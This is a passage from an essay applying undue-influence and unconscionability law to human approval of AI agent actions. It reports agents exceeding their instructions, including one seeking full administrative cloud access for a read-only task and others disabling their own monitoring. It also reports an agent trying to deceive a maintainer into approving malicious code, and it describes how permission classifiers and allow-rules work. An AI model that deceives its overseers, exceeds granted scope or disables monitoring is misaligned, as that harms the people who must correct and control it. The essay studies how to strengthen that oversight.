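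Time matters even more. The political conversations lasted nine minutes or more, and the models were most persuasive when they could give a lot of information. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the billing engineer could have read about 16 words in the four seconds before she approved the deletion, too few for much of an argument. Participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues typically spent 16 seconds on a conventional prompt, which is still only enough time to read about 65 words. A short message can still have some effect. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word message moved political opinions by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation. But for routine requests, inattention and missing facts are probably much greater dangers than persuasion.

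Professional knowledge should give some protection, though perhaps not much. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures don't measure AI's total effect, and knowing about a policy is different from being responsible for a database. Some quiz takers were still deceived when they had money at stake.

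In one respect, overseers at work are likely to resist persuasion less than the quiz takers did. The quiz takers grew more sceptical because the persuader was wrong on about half the questions and they had ten chances to notice. An overseer whose agent is right 99 times out of 100 gets little practice in doubting it. Her trust would be reasonable on average, so she might not question the one request that is wrong.

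The results apply best to decisions that the facts don't settle. In the coin-flip trial, the agent had great influence over how to measure productivity, but much less, if any, over the conclusion once the estimate had been made. Approving a single command is usually like drawing that conclusion, because the command is either safe or not and someone could check. Approving a plan is more like choosing how to measure productivity, since a plan determines which method to use, what to leave out and how much risk to accept, often with good arguments on both sides. The overseer also reads plans more slowly and can discuss them with the agent, which gives the agent more opportunity to argue.

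Claude Code users reject many of the agent's plans. But the trial suggests that many users who accept a plan might have accepted the opposite plan just as readily if the agent had proposed it.

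## When does influence over the overseer invalidate a yes?

Most experts in the coin-flip trial gave the agent's arguments as their own reasons, so an employer can't find out how much an agent influenced an overseer just by asking her. Courts faced a similar difficulty long ago in cases about gifts to religious leaders, carers and relatives. They developed the law of undue influence, which covers both pressure and the misuse of a relationship of trust. A claimant can sometimes succeed without proving that anyone pressured her.

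### A gift to a sisterhood

The leading English case on gifts began in 1870, when a woman in her late twenties named Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood in London. She took a vow of poverty and agreed to obey its head, the lady superior. Over the next few years, she gave the superior money and railway stock inherited from her father. She left in 1879 and sued to recover the gifts in 1885.

In *Allcard v Skinner*, as Allen (2022) describes it, two courts disagreed about whether Allcard had given freely. The first judge found that she had acted with "intelligent intention" and had taken advice from her brother, a barrister, before some of the earlier gifts. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that the evidence showed she was unusually intelligent. The Court of Appeal accepted that nobody had pressed her to join and that the superior had not used the gifts for personal gain. But it looked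 at her situation when she made the gifts, and by then she couldn't seek outside advice without the superior's consent. The superior could not show that Allcard had decided independently, so the court found undue influence. Allcard still lost, because she had waited six years after leaving to sue.

An employer could easily repeat the first judge's mistake by treating an engineer's early, sceptical tests of an agent as proof that she still decides for herself months later.

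### From trust to an inference

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restated the law of undue influence in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001). *Undue Influence* (Hill, 2025) still lists it among the most prominent cases. The court decided eight appeals about wives who had offered their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. Four of the seven wives fighting a bank won their appeals, but Mrs Etridge lost hers.

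Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, wrote that influence is undue when the consent it produces can't fairly count as "the expression of a person's free will". A claimant can prove this by showing overt pressure, such as an unlawful threat, or by relying on her relationship with the other party. Someone who trusts another person to look after her affairs may agree to whatever he proposes, so he can abuse that trust without any threat or open persuasion.

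A claimant who relies on the relationship must first prove that she trusted the other party in this way. She must then show that the transaction calls for an explanation because ordinary motives, such as friendship or family loyalty, don't readily account for it. If she proves both, the court may infer that the other party abused her trust unless he produces evidence to the contrary. Lawyers call this a presumption of undue influence, but it shifts only the evidential burden, which is the need to produce evidence on the point. At the end of the trial, the judge still weighs all the evidence and decides whether the claimant has proved her case.

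In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, courts presume influence and don't allow anyone to dispute it. But a transaction is suspect only if it also calls for an explanation. Otherwise, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, every child's Christmas present to a parent would be suspect. The greater the disadvantage to the vulnerable person, the stronger the explanation has to be.

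The Court of Appeal's decision in *Hammond v Osborn* (2002) shows how little misconduct a claimant may have to prove. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, gave £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets, to Susan Osborn, a neighbour who helped care for him. The trial judge found that the gift was Pritler's own idea, that he understood he was making it, and that Osborn had not pressed him. The appeal judges still set it aside, because he had no independent advice and nobody had told him how much he was giving away or that cashing in his investments would leave him with a tax bill of nearly £50,000.

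Osborn's lawyer argued that she had done nothing wrong. The judges doubted this, because she had lied about the money after Pritler's death, but they held that good behaviour would not have been a defence. Lord Justice Ward quoted a textbook's summary that "the problem is not lack of understanding but lack of independence". He also quoted the explanation in *Allcard* that courts shift the burden of proof because this sort of influence can be impossible to prove directly.

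An employer could examine an approval in the same way. After fifty-nine requests without trouble, the billing engineer had probably come to rely on the agent's judgment. Her approval also needs explaining, because a competent engineer doesn't normally delete live data in the evening without checking the backup when the job could wait until morning. Anyone who wants to rely on her approval should then have to show that she decided independently, and a log entry recording her yes isn't enough. Her approval of a routine test run would need no explanation, however much she trusted the agent.

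Undue influence law usually protects people from losing their own property, whereas the engineer was risking her employer's data and its customers' records. But Lord Nicholls confirmed that a transaction can fail even if it did not disadvantage the person under influence. The agent also had nothing to gain, though the superior in *Allcard* didn't profit personally either.

### What independent advice must contain

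The most common way to rebut the inference is to show that the person had independent advice. In *Etridge*, the banks needed this evidence even though they had not influenced anyone. The House of Lords held that a bank is "put on inquiry" whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts. The bank must then take reasonable steps to make sure she understands the practical consequences, usually by asking her solicitor for written confirmation. It doesn't have to investigate the marriage, which would be intrusive and inconclusive.

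This arrangement resembles an approval request more closely than a gift does. The husband seeks his wife's signature and the bank relies on it, just as the agent seeks the overseer's approval and her employer relies on it. An employer that knows how readily people follow agents shouldn't treat every yes as independent merely because the employer took no part in the persuasion.

Lord Nicholls set out a "core minimum" of advice, which an independent reviewer could adapt for the billing database.

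| What the solicitor must do | What a reviewer could do for the engineer |
|---|---|
| Explain the documents and their practical consequences, such as losing her home | Explain what the deletion removes and which customers it affects |
| Explain how serious the risk is, including the size of the debt and what else could repay it | Establish how much data she could lose and whether a working backup exists |
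| Tell her clearly that she has a choice and that the decision is hers alone | Tell her that she can refuse and that waiting would do little harm |
| Ask whether she wants to proceed or would prefer to negotiate | Ask whether she wants to approve, postpone or change the action |

The solicitor must meet the wife face to face, without her husband, and avoid technical language. The bank must send him the financial information he needs, and if it doesn't, he should refuse to confirm that he has advised her. He generally can't veto the transaction, because an adult is free to make an unwise decision for her own reasons. But he should stop acting for her if it is "glaringly obvious" that she is being grievously wronged.

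Even advice that covers all of this may not save a transaction. A person can understand exactly what she is doing and still be under someone's influence, so whether the advice freed her from it is a question of fact. Advice can also be worthless. The wives' lawyers called the existing system "a charade", and Lord Nicholls found the quality of the advice the most disturbing feature of some of the appeals. Even so, a bank may normally rely on the solicitor's confirmation, and a wife who received bad advice must sue the solicitor. The bank loses this protection if it knows, or should have realised from facts it knows, that she was not properly advised.

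A human colleague is better placed to advise the overseer than a second copy of the agent, provided she examines more than the agent's summary. The copy would probably make the same recommendation, and it has no professional duties to the overseer. The House of Lords allowed a wife's solicitor to act for her husband as well, partly to save money, but it relied on the solicitor's duty to serve the wife alone when advising her and to stop if another interest gets in the way. If the company's records show that second reviewers approve everything within seconds, the company is in the position of a bank that should have realised the advice was inadequate.

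### Signs of excessive persuasion

American courts have given a more detailed account of pressure. In June 1964, police in California arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity. By his account, he had gone forty hours without sleep when his principal and the district superintendent came to his apartment. They told him they had his best interests at heart and there was no time to consult a lawyer. They said the district would dismiss him and publicise the case if he didn't resign immediately. He resigned. A court dismissed the charges in July, and he later sued to get his job back.

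In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California appeal court held that these allegations, if true, could amount to undue influence. They did not amount to duress, because the district was entitled to begin dismissal proceedings. They were also insufficient to establish fraud. The court described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It results from excessive pressure on a susceptible person and doesn't require a false statement.

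The court listed seven signs of such overpersuasion:

- discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time
- completion in an unusual place
- a demand to finish at once
- extreme emphasis on the dangers of delay
- several persuaders against one person
- no outside adviser for the weaker party
- statements that there is no time to get advice

No single sign is decisive, but several together may show that the persuasion was excessive. The susceptibility can be temporary and fall well short of incapacity, so the billing engineer's tiredness could matter here even though it would not have affected her legal capacity. Her agent made its request late in the day, when she had no adviser, and recommended approval, but it did not press her. Those facts would probably not be enough under *Odorizzi*. She would have a much stronger case if the agent had falsely warned that the system would fail within minutes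 and repeated the request each time she refused.

Contract law also addresses influence by someone outside the bargain. Section 177 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, defines undue influence as unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies them in assuming that he won't act against their welfare. The victim can set the contract aside. If an outsider did the persuading, however, the contract stands if the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know about the influence, and either gave something of value or materially relied on the deal.

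Maine's highest court adopted section 177 in *Russo v. Miller* (1989). Sandra Russo, who had a long history of psychiatric illness, sold her land soon after leaving hospital. A neighbour had encouraged her to sell and told her what the land was worth. Russo herself set the terms and insisted on signing immediately, and when the buyers' lawyer asked, she said she was signing of her own free will. The court still upheld a decision to set the sale aside, taking account of the low price, her vulnerability and her lack of independent advice. The buyers argued that they had not influenced her, but the court found enough evidence that the neighbour and her husband had acted as their undisclosed agents.

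An "Are you sure?" prompt therefore gives an employer little assurance that the overseer decided freely. An employer that deploys an agent also cannot easily dismiss the agent's persuasion as coming from an outsider.

California now has a statutory definition for cases of elder abuse, which took effect in 2014. It requires excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and "results in inequity". The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code* directs judges to consider four factors:

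- the victim's vulnerability
- the influencer's apparent authority
- the tactics
- the fairness of the result

Quinn and Heisler (2019), in *Undue Influence*, explain that judges must consider all four but need not find all four present. An unfair result is not enough by itself.

Several of the statute's examples fit AI agents. Apparent authority can come from expertise, and the listed tactics include haste and controlling access to information. A departure from what the victim previously intended can be evidence of an unfair result. An employer could check for such a departure by comparing the plan an engineer wrote before consulting the agent with the one she approved afterwards. A difference wouldn't prove undue influence, because good advice also changes plans, but it would be a reason to ask what convinced her.

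### Impaired judgment or wrongdoing?

Legal scholars disagree about why undue influence should invalidate a decision when nobody has threatened or deceived the person who made it. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Key debates* presents the dispute as whether the doctrine rests on the defendant's wrongdoing or on the claimant's side of the transaction. Birks and Chin argue in *On the Nature of Undue Influence* that the fault lies in the claimant's judgment, because she depends so heavily on the other party that her consent falls well below the normal standard of autonomy, even if he has behaved well. Bigwood, whose 1996 article contrasts "impaired consent" with "wicked exploitation", bases the doctrine instead on the stronger party's abuse of his position.

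Some results are easier to explain on Birks and Chin's view. In an Australian case that Allen describes, a Hare Krishna follower gave her family home to the founders of a community, who had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching about giving. Outsiders handled the transfer. The judge accepted that nobody had exploited her but still found undue influence. In the American case *Webber v. Phipps*, the court likewise said that even if the defendant had not knowingly sought an advantage, "the result of what was done was the same".

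But the judges' language often favours Bigwood. In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls wrote that undue influence "means that influence has been misused", and he described the inference from trust as one that the stronger party preferred his own interests. Lord Justice Bowen's judgment in *Allcard* suggests how to reconcile the two views. He said the rule restricts the recipient, who may not benefit unless the giver had a full opportunity to take outside advice, rather than limiting what the giver may do with her property. On this reading, the superior's fault was to accept the gifts without making sure that Allcard could decide independently.

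On one theory, only wrongdoing by the party seeking approval can invalidate it. On the other, impaired judgment is enough. When both parties are human, the two theories usually lead to the same result, since somebody who accepts a fortune from a dependent friend can at least be blamed for not sending him to a lawyer. They can lead to different results when an overseer trusts an honest AI agent too much. Suppose the agent describes each action accurately, mentions every obstacle and never presses her. After a year of good results, she stops forming her own opinion and approves whatever it recommends. Her approval is valid under the first theory because the agent has done nothing wrong, but it may be invalid under the second because her judgment is impaired.

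For approval requests, the better test is whether the overseer's judgment was impaired. The employer wants a decision that is independent of the agent, and the agent's honesty doesn't make it independent. Dependence is hard to recognise from outside, because a high approval rate is weak evidence of it. It is therefore important to ask also whether the particular approval calls for an explanation, which depends on the action and can be judged without knowing the overseer's state of mind.

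Wrongdoing matters more when deciding who should pay for the harm, and the relevant conduct is then that of people and companies. Rida expects European courts to apply their existing rules on mistake, fraud and duress, including abuse of dependency. Dependency could arise, for example, if people effectively had to use an AI assistant to access a service. A pushy interface could also support a finding of fraud against the business that designed it. By Bowen's reasoning, an employer could also be at fault if it kept relying on its engineers' approvals while knowing that they had stopped questioning an agent.

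### An honest case and a deceptive one

In the coin-flip trial, an agent made its best honest case to experts who trusted it, and they usually followed its recommendation. Their decisions would still pass most of the legal tests. Both options were reasonable at every step, so neither choice called for an explanation. The agent did not invent emergencies or discourage anyone from seeking advice. Under California's factors, its apparent expertise would count towards a finding of undue influence, but its tactics and the result would count against such a finding. An analyst was "led but not driven", in the words of *Odorizzi*, when she gave up part of her own plan after hearing a good argument.

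The agent's secretly assigned preferences are harder to defend. Lord Nicholls held that a husband whose wife relies on him for major financial decisions owes her candour and fairness. By analogy, somebody who relies on an adviser should be able to assume that a third party hasn't chosen the adviser's conclusions in advance. The assigned preferences did little harm in an experiment with a fictional client. But if a cloud company secretly instructed an agent to favour its more expensive services, an overseer's approval to buy them would be doubtful even if every argument the agent gave her was true.

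Outright deception is easier to judge. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026), an agent that AISI was testing in July 2026 tried to deceive a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused, so there was no approval to invalidate. If the deception had worked, the agent's own records could have proved it directly. The agent was a stranger to the maintainer, and there would have been no need to infer undue influence from a relationship of trust.

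A theory based on wrongdoing would still make validity depend on what the agent knew, which can be hard to establish. In *Odorizzi*, the California court required a claim of fraud to allege that the speaker knew a statement was false and intended the other person to rely on it. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed that it was in a fictional test. The validity of an approval shouldn't depend on what the agent understood, because a maintainer who believed that malicious code was harmless would not have knowingly authorised it in either case.

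Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that humans create agents and give them their tasks, so "people have to take responsibility for that". The incident shows that an agent can try to obtain approval by deception, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks.

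### Would this rule out useful advice?

A sceptic could object that every good adviser influences decisions, and the best influence them most. If influence invalidated an approval, an engineer would have to ignore a capable agent or risk having her approvals set aside. Her employer would lose much of the benefit of using the agent.

The law avoids this result by permitting ordinary persuasion. Lord Nicholls observed that people constantly try to influence each other's decisions, and he allowed a husband to exaggerate his business prospects somewhat, but not to explain the transaction inaccurately. In *Odorizzi*, the California court said that a woman who buys a dress on impulse can't return it because the saleswoman used all her wiles. It also said the school superintendent could properly have sought Odorizzi's resignation by calling him to the office during business hours, explaining the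 rules and the alternative of resigning, and letting him take advice and return the next day.

An agent can likewise recommend the deletion as strongly as the evidence allows. But serious and surprising requests need a different procedure, one that gives the overseer time, independent information and a real opportunity to refuse. She doesn't need anyone else to endorse her decision. Lord Nicholls quoted an earlier judge's remark that independent advice does not mean "independent and competent approval".

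This reply depends on someone deciding which approvals are surprising, and that judgment can be prejudiced. Spivack (2010) argues that in will disputes, the doctrine of undue influence tends to keep inheritances within families, or within relationships that fit social norms, instead of protecting people's freedom to leave their property as they choose. *Allcard* also gives some reason for concern because, as Allen notes, English society at the time was deeply suspicious of religious sisterhoods. An employer could likewise treat an unconventional but well-considered decision as a sign that the agent had unduly influenced the engineer. The employer can reduce this risk by specifying in advance which actions need an explanation, and by accepting a good one even if a manager would have chosen differently.

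An overseer may also defer because the agent really is better at the task. Her deference may be sensible, as it is when a family doctor follows a specialist's recommendation. If she checked the important facts and could have refused, her approval can still be valid. But if she would have approved the opposite recommendation just as readily, her yes adds almost nothing to the agent's judgment. The employer may still have good grounds for letting the agent proceed, but those grounds would have to come from evidence about the agent's reliability.

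## Are blanket permissions and one-sided approval terms valid?

An overseer can also approve a request because she has little choice, even if nobody tries to persuade her. A deadline may leave her no time to read it, or refusing may be so awkward that approving is the only practical answer. She may also have given a broad permission months ago that the agent still relies on. Contract law deals with comparable bargains through the doctrine of unconscionability, which lets a court refuse to enforce an agreement because of how one party obtained it, how one-sided it is, or both.

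### Unfair process and unfair terms

The D.C. Circuit's *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co* (1965) concerned Ora Lee Williams, who bought household goods on instalments from a store in Washington. An obscure clause in the printed contract spread each payment across everything she had bought there, so she owned nothing outright until she had paid for all of it. By 1962 she owed $164. The store then sold her a stereo for $514.95, although it knew she was supporting herself and seven children on $218 a month from the government. When she missed payments, the store tried to repossess everything she had bought since December 1957.

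The lower courts ruled for the store, though one strongly condemned its conduct. The federal appeals court held that judges may refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract. It described unconscionability as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one party, together with terms that unreasonably favour the other. It returned the case to the trial court for findings on whether Williams's contracts met this description.

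In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services* (2000), the California Supreme Court explained how procedural and substantive unconscionability combine. Procedural unconscionability is unfairness in how a contract is made, through oppression or surprise arising from unequal bargaining power, and substantive unconscionability is unfairness in the terms themselves. To get their jobs, the employees in the case had to agree to take any wrongful-termination claim to private arbitration, and the agreement limited their damages to the pay they had lost by the time of the arbitrator's award. The employer could still sue them in court.

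In California, both an unfair process and harsh terms must be present for a court to refuse to enforce a contract, but not in equal amounts. Courts use a sliding scale, on which harsher terms require less evidence of an unfair process, and vice versa. The scale works roughly as if courts scored each element from 0 to 10 and multiplied the scores, though they don't actually calculate this, so the contract stands if either score is zero.

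The recent case *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan* shows how firmly California separates unfair terms from an unfair process. An employer's arbitration form was extremely hard to read, and the trial judge took this as a sign that its terms were unfair. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Holds That Legibility And Prominence Of Arbitration Provisions* (2026) reports that the California Supreme Court disagreed, because tiny print can't make a fair term unfair. But the print did make the process very unfair. According to JD Supra's *California Supreme Court Addresses Enforceability of “Visually Impenetrable” Arbitration Provision*, this meant that a low degree of unfairness in the terms would be enough to make the agreement unenforceable, and the trial judge had to look for it.

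### Must the stronger party know?

Australian courts give more weight to what the stronger party knew. Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* contains long extracts from the leading case, which the High Court of Australia decided in 1983. Vincenzo Amadio, whose building company could not pay its debts, asked his parents to guarantee its bank account. They were Italian migrants in their seventies with limited written English. He told them the guarantee was for about $50,000 and would last about six months.

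The bank manager brought a long document to the parents' kitchen after lunch. When the father said it was only for six months, the manager corrected him but did not mention that the amount was unlimited. The parents signed without reading it. The company soon collapsed, and the bank claimed almost $240,000.

The court refused to let the bank enforce any of the guarantee. Three of the five judges found that the parents were at a special disadvantage, meaning their circumstances seriously affected their ability to judge their own interests. The bank knew or should have realised this, and still took their signatures without making sure they had proper advice. In such a case, the stronger party must show that the transaction was fair, just and reasonable. Chief Justice Gibbs ruled for the parents only because the bank had failed to disclose unusual dealings with their son's company. Justice Dawson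 dissented because he thought the bank had not exploited the parents.

Canadian law doesn't require the stronger party to have known that the other was vulnerable. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), a food delivery driver in Toronto wanted to sue Uber over his employment rights. To work for Uber, he had clicked to accept a standard contract that sent disputes to arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting arbitration cost US$14,500, which the contract didn't mention. According to the court's *Case in Brief* (2020), the driver earned C$400 to C$600 a week before tax and expenses.

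Seven of the nine judges held the clause unconscionable. They required only an inequality of bargaining power and a resulting bargain that unduly favours the stronger party or harms the weaker one. Bargaining power is unequal when someone can't adequately protect her interests. Uber wanted the test to require deliberate exploitation as well, but the judges rejected this because inadvertent exploitation leaves the weaker party just as badly off.

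| Jurisdiction | Problem with the process | Problem with the terms | Must the stronger party know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit | No meaningful choice | Unreasonably favour the other party | Not part of the definition |
| California | Oppression or surprise | Harsh or one-sided, without a good reason | Not part of the test |
| Australia | Special disadvantage | Usually a poor price, but this is not essential | Yes, or it should have known |
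| Canada | Unable to protect her own interests | Undue advantage or disadvantage | No |

The Canadian approach suits approval requests better, because an overseer can lack the time to read a permission prompt even if its designer never meant to rush anyone.

### Deadlines, targets and prompts with one practical answer

Suppose the billing engineer's employer expects her to handle sixty requests in ten minutes each day, or ten seconds per request. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people typically spent 33 seconds on the fuller prompt. At that pace, sixty requests would take 33 minutes. She can meet her employer's target only by not reading most of what she approves, so the employer can't reasonably treat her approvals as proof that somebody checked the requests.

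In a genuine emergency, such as an intruder copying customer data, the time pressure comes from the attack, and a quick approval may be the best decision available. The Supreme Court of Canada discusses rescues at sea, where a stranded captain would accept almost any price. Since nearly any rescue leaves the captain better off, the court says the emphasis should be on whether the rescuer gained too much. By analogy, an engineer's hurried approval should cover blocking the intruder's connection, but not the permanent administrator access that the agent requested in the same message.

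Some prompts are hard to refuse. The agent may ask again until the engineer gives in, or she may lose an hour of its work if she says no. A take-it-or-leave-it choice doesn't by itself make an approval defective, just as a standard contract doesn't by itself establish unequal bargaining power in Canada. A yes-or-no prompt is acceptable if the engineer loses little by refusing. An employer can check this by tracking what happens after engineers refuse, including whether refusals lower their performance ratings.

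Software can reduce the downsides of refusing a request. When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. When an engineer refuses a request, the agent should likewise propose another way to do the job instead of repeating the request.

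### What are the terms of an approval?

Unconscionability fits approval requests imperfectly because an approval is not an exchange. The engineer doesn't sell anything to the agent, and the data at risk belongs to her employer or its customers. There is therefore no way to compare what each side gives and receives, as a court might compare a house with its price.

An approval is more like the guarantee in *Amadio* than a sale. The parents received nothing from the bank themselves because the benefit went to their son's company. Justice Deane held that a transaction can be unfair to the weaker party even if the stronger party gives adequate value, and he used guarantees as an example because the value may go to someone else. Similarly, an approval can give an employer faster work while its customers bear the risk and the engineer takes the blame.

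That distribution of risk is too common to count as a defect by itself, because most employees make decisions that benefit their employer. It is more useful to call an approval "one-sided" when it permits far more than the task needs. Anthropic describes an incident in which someone asked its agent to set up read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier blocked it. If a tired engineer had approved that role, the gap between the access she needed and the access she granted would have been a reason to doubt her approval.

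The options in a prompt can also be one-sided. Claude Code's permission prompt lets a user make a yes permanent with one click, but a no applies only once unless she or her organisation writes a rule in the settings. In *Armendariz*, the California Supreme Court required a "modicum of bilaterality", so an employer needed a reasonable justification to impose arbitration on its employees while exempting its own claims. A lasting no would prevent interruptions just as a lasting yes does, so a developer who cites that benefit hasn't explained why the prompt offers only the lasting yes.

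### Does it matter what she approved?

On one view, validity should depend only on how a person decided. Justice Côté, dissenting in *Heller*, called the freedom to bind oneself by agreement one of a free people's most important liberties. She would have sent the driver to arbitration on condition that Uber advance the money to start it. Judge Danaher, dissenting in *Williams*, thought the buyer seemed to have known exactly where she stood. He also suggested that poor customers may need credit, and that stores that take the risk of selling to them on credit expect some protection.

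This view is attractive for approval requests because it separates whether an action was authorised from whether it was a good idea. If the content of a decision could invalidate it, an employer could disown any approval it later regretted and blame the agent's supplier or the engineer.

But what someone agreed to can also be evidence of how she decided. The majority in *Heller* reasoned that people seldom accept a very bad bargain when they can protect themselves, so a clearly unfair bargain may be evidence that the person who accepted it couldn't. Courts reason similarly about undue influence when a gift calls for an explanation. Someone who believes that only the process matters can accept this, because the terms are just evidence about the process.

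In his separate opinion in *Heller*, Justice Brown went further and treated some terms as unenforceable even if the parties agreed to them fairly. He thought the arbitration clause was invalid because it effectively denied the driver access to justice, which is contrary to public policy. He also criticized the majority for greatly expanding unconscionability without giving meaningful guidance on how to apply it.

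Agent developers already set some such limits. In auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. These limits are fairer to an overseer than a judgment made after an accident, because everyone can know about them in advance.

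Apart from such prohibitions, the content of a request should affect only how much evidence of a real decision the employer needs, as it does with capacity. If the billing engineer had read about the failed backup, considered waiting, and approved the deletion anyway, her decision would be unwise but valid, as long as she had the authority to make it. The sliding scale gives the same result, since nothing was wrong with the process. If someone approves a harmless test run without reading the request, nobody has a reason to set the approval aside, but the employer still shouldn't count it as a check.

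### Permissions that outlast the task

Many users of coding agents have stopped answering individual prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands by June 2026, which is a line in a settings file that lets matching commands run without a prompt. In addition, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

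Some of the behavior behind these figures is not reckless. A rule that lets the agent run one project's tests is sensible, and the 62% includes people who turned off prompts for a single harmless command. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it. Some users may also have been working in isolated environments where an agent could do little damage.

The breadth of the rules is more worrying. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules covering every command that starts a program such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python script can delete files, send data or change a database. If both percentages refer to all active users, almost everyone with an allow-rule has effectively permitted everything. If they refer only to users with rules, about 24% of active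 users have done so.

Too many prompts can drive people to grant blanket permissions. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. An employer that requires approval for every trivial command may therefore lead its staff to run commands without any approval.

Unconscionability helps little with an old permission, because courts judge a bargain by the circumstances in which the parties made it. The Supreme Court of Canada says the doctrine doesn't apply to agreements that only later work badly for someone. A permission that was reasonable in March may cause harm in June even though nothing was wrong with how the engineer gave it. It is more useful to ask whether the permission ever covered what the agent did in June.

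The Canadian judges quote the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who argued that a customer who signs a standard printed contract has really agreed to a few negotiated terms and the general type of transaction. She has also given "a blanket assent" to the unread terms, but only if they are not unreasonable and don't undermine the terms she negotiated. On this approach, a standing permission covers the ordinary details of the work the engineer had in mind, including many she never thought about, but not a drastic action she had no reason to expect.

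### Authority to act for someone else

The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has more detailed rules about scope. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it is not an agent in this sense, but the rules still help interpret an instruction.

A person who acts for someone else, called the principal, has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes the principal wants her to do, based on what the principal has said or done. This authority covers the normal steps of a task, so an assistant told to book a conference room may also pay the usual deposit, but may not buy the building, even if the company card would cover it. For an AI agent, we can ask what a reasonable reader of the engineer's instructions would think the engineer wanted, so we don't have to decide what the agent believed.

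Apparent authority protects outsiders. Suppose a company introduces someone as its purchasing manager but privately forbids her to sign contracts above €10,000. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can usually enforce a €15,000 order, even though the manager exceeded her instructions, because the company's conduct made her authority look real. Similarly, a cloud provider that receives a deletion command with valid credentials may be entitled to carry it out, even if no one at the company wanted the deletion. That entitlement doesn't show that the engineer authorised the deletion.

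A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards. This generally has the same effect as permission given in advance, but a principal who didn't know the material facts isn't bound by it. If the engineer learns that a script has deleted some records and replies "fine", she hasn't ratified the deletion if she mistakenly thought the records were duplicates. Ratification can settle who is responsible, but it can't replace oversight because by then nobody can stop the action.

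Agents can badly misread the scope of an instruction. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission for something else (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Broad consent in medical research

Someone who donates blood to a biobank can't consent separately to studies that nobody has designed yet, so many biobanks ask for broad consent, which covers future research of a described kind. Ethicists distinguish this from blanket consent, which has no limits. Under broad consent, the donor typically learns what kinds of research may follow and how long the biobank may keep her sample. A committee reviews later studies, and she can withdraw.

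Broad consent is acceptable largely because of these continuing safeguards. The committee uses the donor's original decision to judge which studies she might accept, and it examines details she never saw. A standing permission could work the same way if it described a kind of action, such as reading from the analytics tables, and something else reviewed each action under it. Auto mode partly resembles this arrangement, with the classifier in the committee's place. But Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier, while a research committee is supposed to be independent of the researchers.

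Agency law and broad consent can give different answers. Agency law starts from the principal's purpose, so it can exclude an action that a permission literally covers. Broad consent relies more on the stated category and later review, so it can include a study that would have surprised the donor. For AI agents, purpose should take priority when an action is destructive, because a single script can destroy years of records, while a donor usually risks little from one more study of her stored blood.

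### Expiry and withdrawal

A principal can withdraw authority by telling the person who acts for her. Authority can also end without notice when circumstances change so much that the person should realise the principal would no longer agree. A settings file can't make that judgment, so an allow-rule without an expiry date keeps working after the engineer has finished the task, forgotten the rule or given the agent access to new systems.

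Giving an agent new access is especially dangerous because it expands an old permission without anyone asking about it. In *Williams*, each new purchase put more of the buyer's earlier purchases at risk. Similarly, a rule that allows Python scripts lets the agent do more whenever somebody gives it another password. The rule may have been harmless when the agent could reach only a folder of spreadsheets, and the engineer who adds the production password may not remember that the rule exists.

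Standing permissions should therefore expire when the task ends, when the agent gains access to a more sensitive system, or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. The engineer also needs to see which permissions are active. Withdrawing a permission should stop scripts already running under it if they can be stopped safely, since changing a settings file does not stop a deletion in progress.

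A user who switches modes may wrongly think an old permission is gone. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as a rule allowing all Python commands, so that the classifier can review what those rules would have let through. But the rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

### A Python script that deletes customer records

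Suppose an engineer asks an agent in March to draw charts of customer usage. The agent needs to run several Python scripts, and after the third approval prompt she sets a rule that allows all Python commands. In June, using manual approval, she asks it to "remove the old test accounts". The agent writes a Python script that deletes every account without a purchase in the past year. Because of the March rule, the script runs without a prompt, and it deletes the accounts of 1,200 real customers along with the test accounts.

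The rule matches the command, so the software worked as designed. But she created the rule for producing charts. A reasonable reader would take it to cover reading data, doing calculations and saving images, and perhaps deleting temporary files. Deleting customers isn't part of producing charts, so the March permission gave the agent no actual authority to do it.

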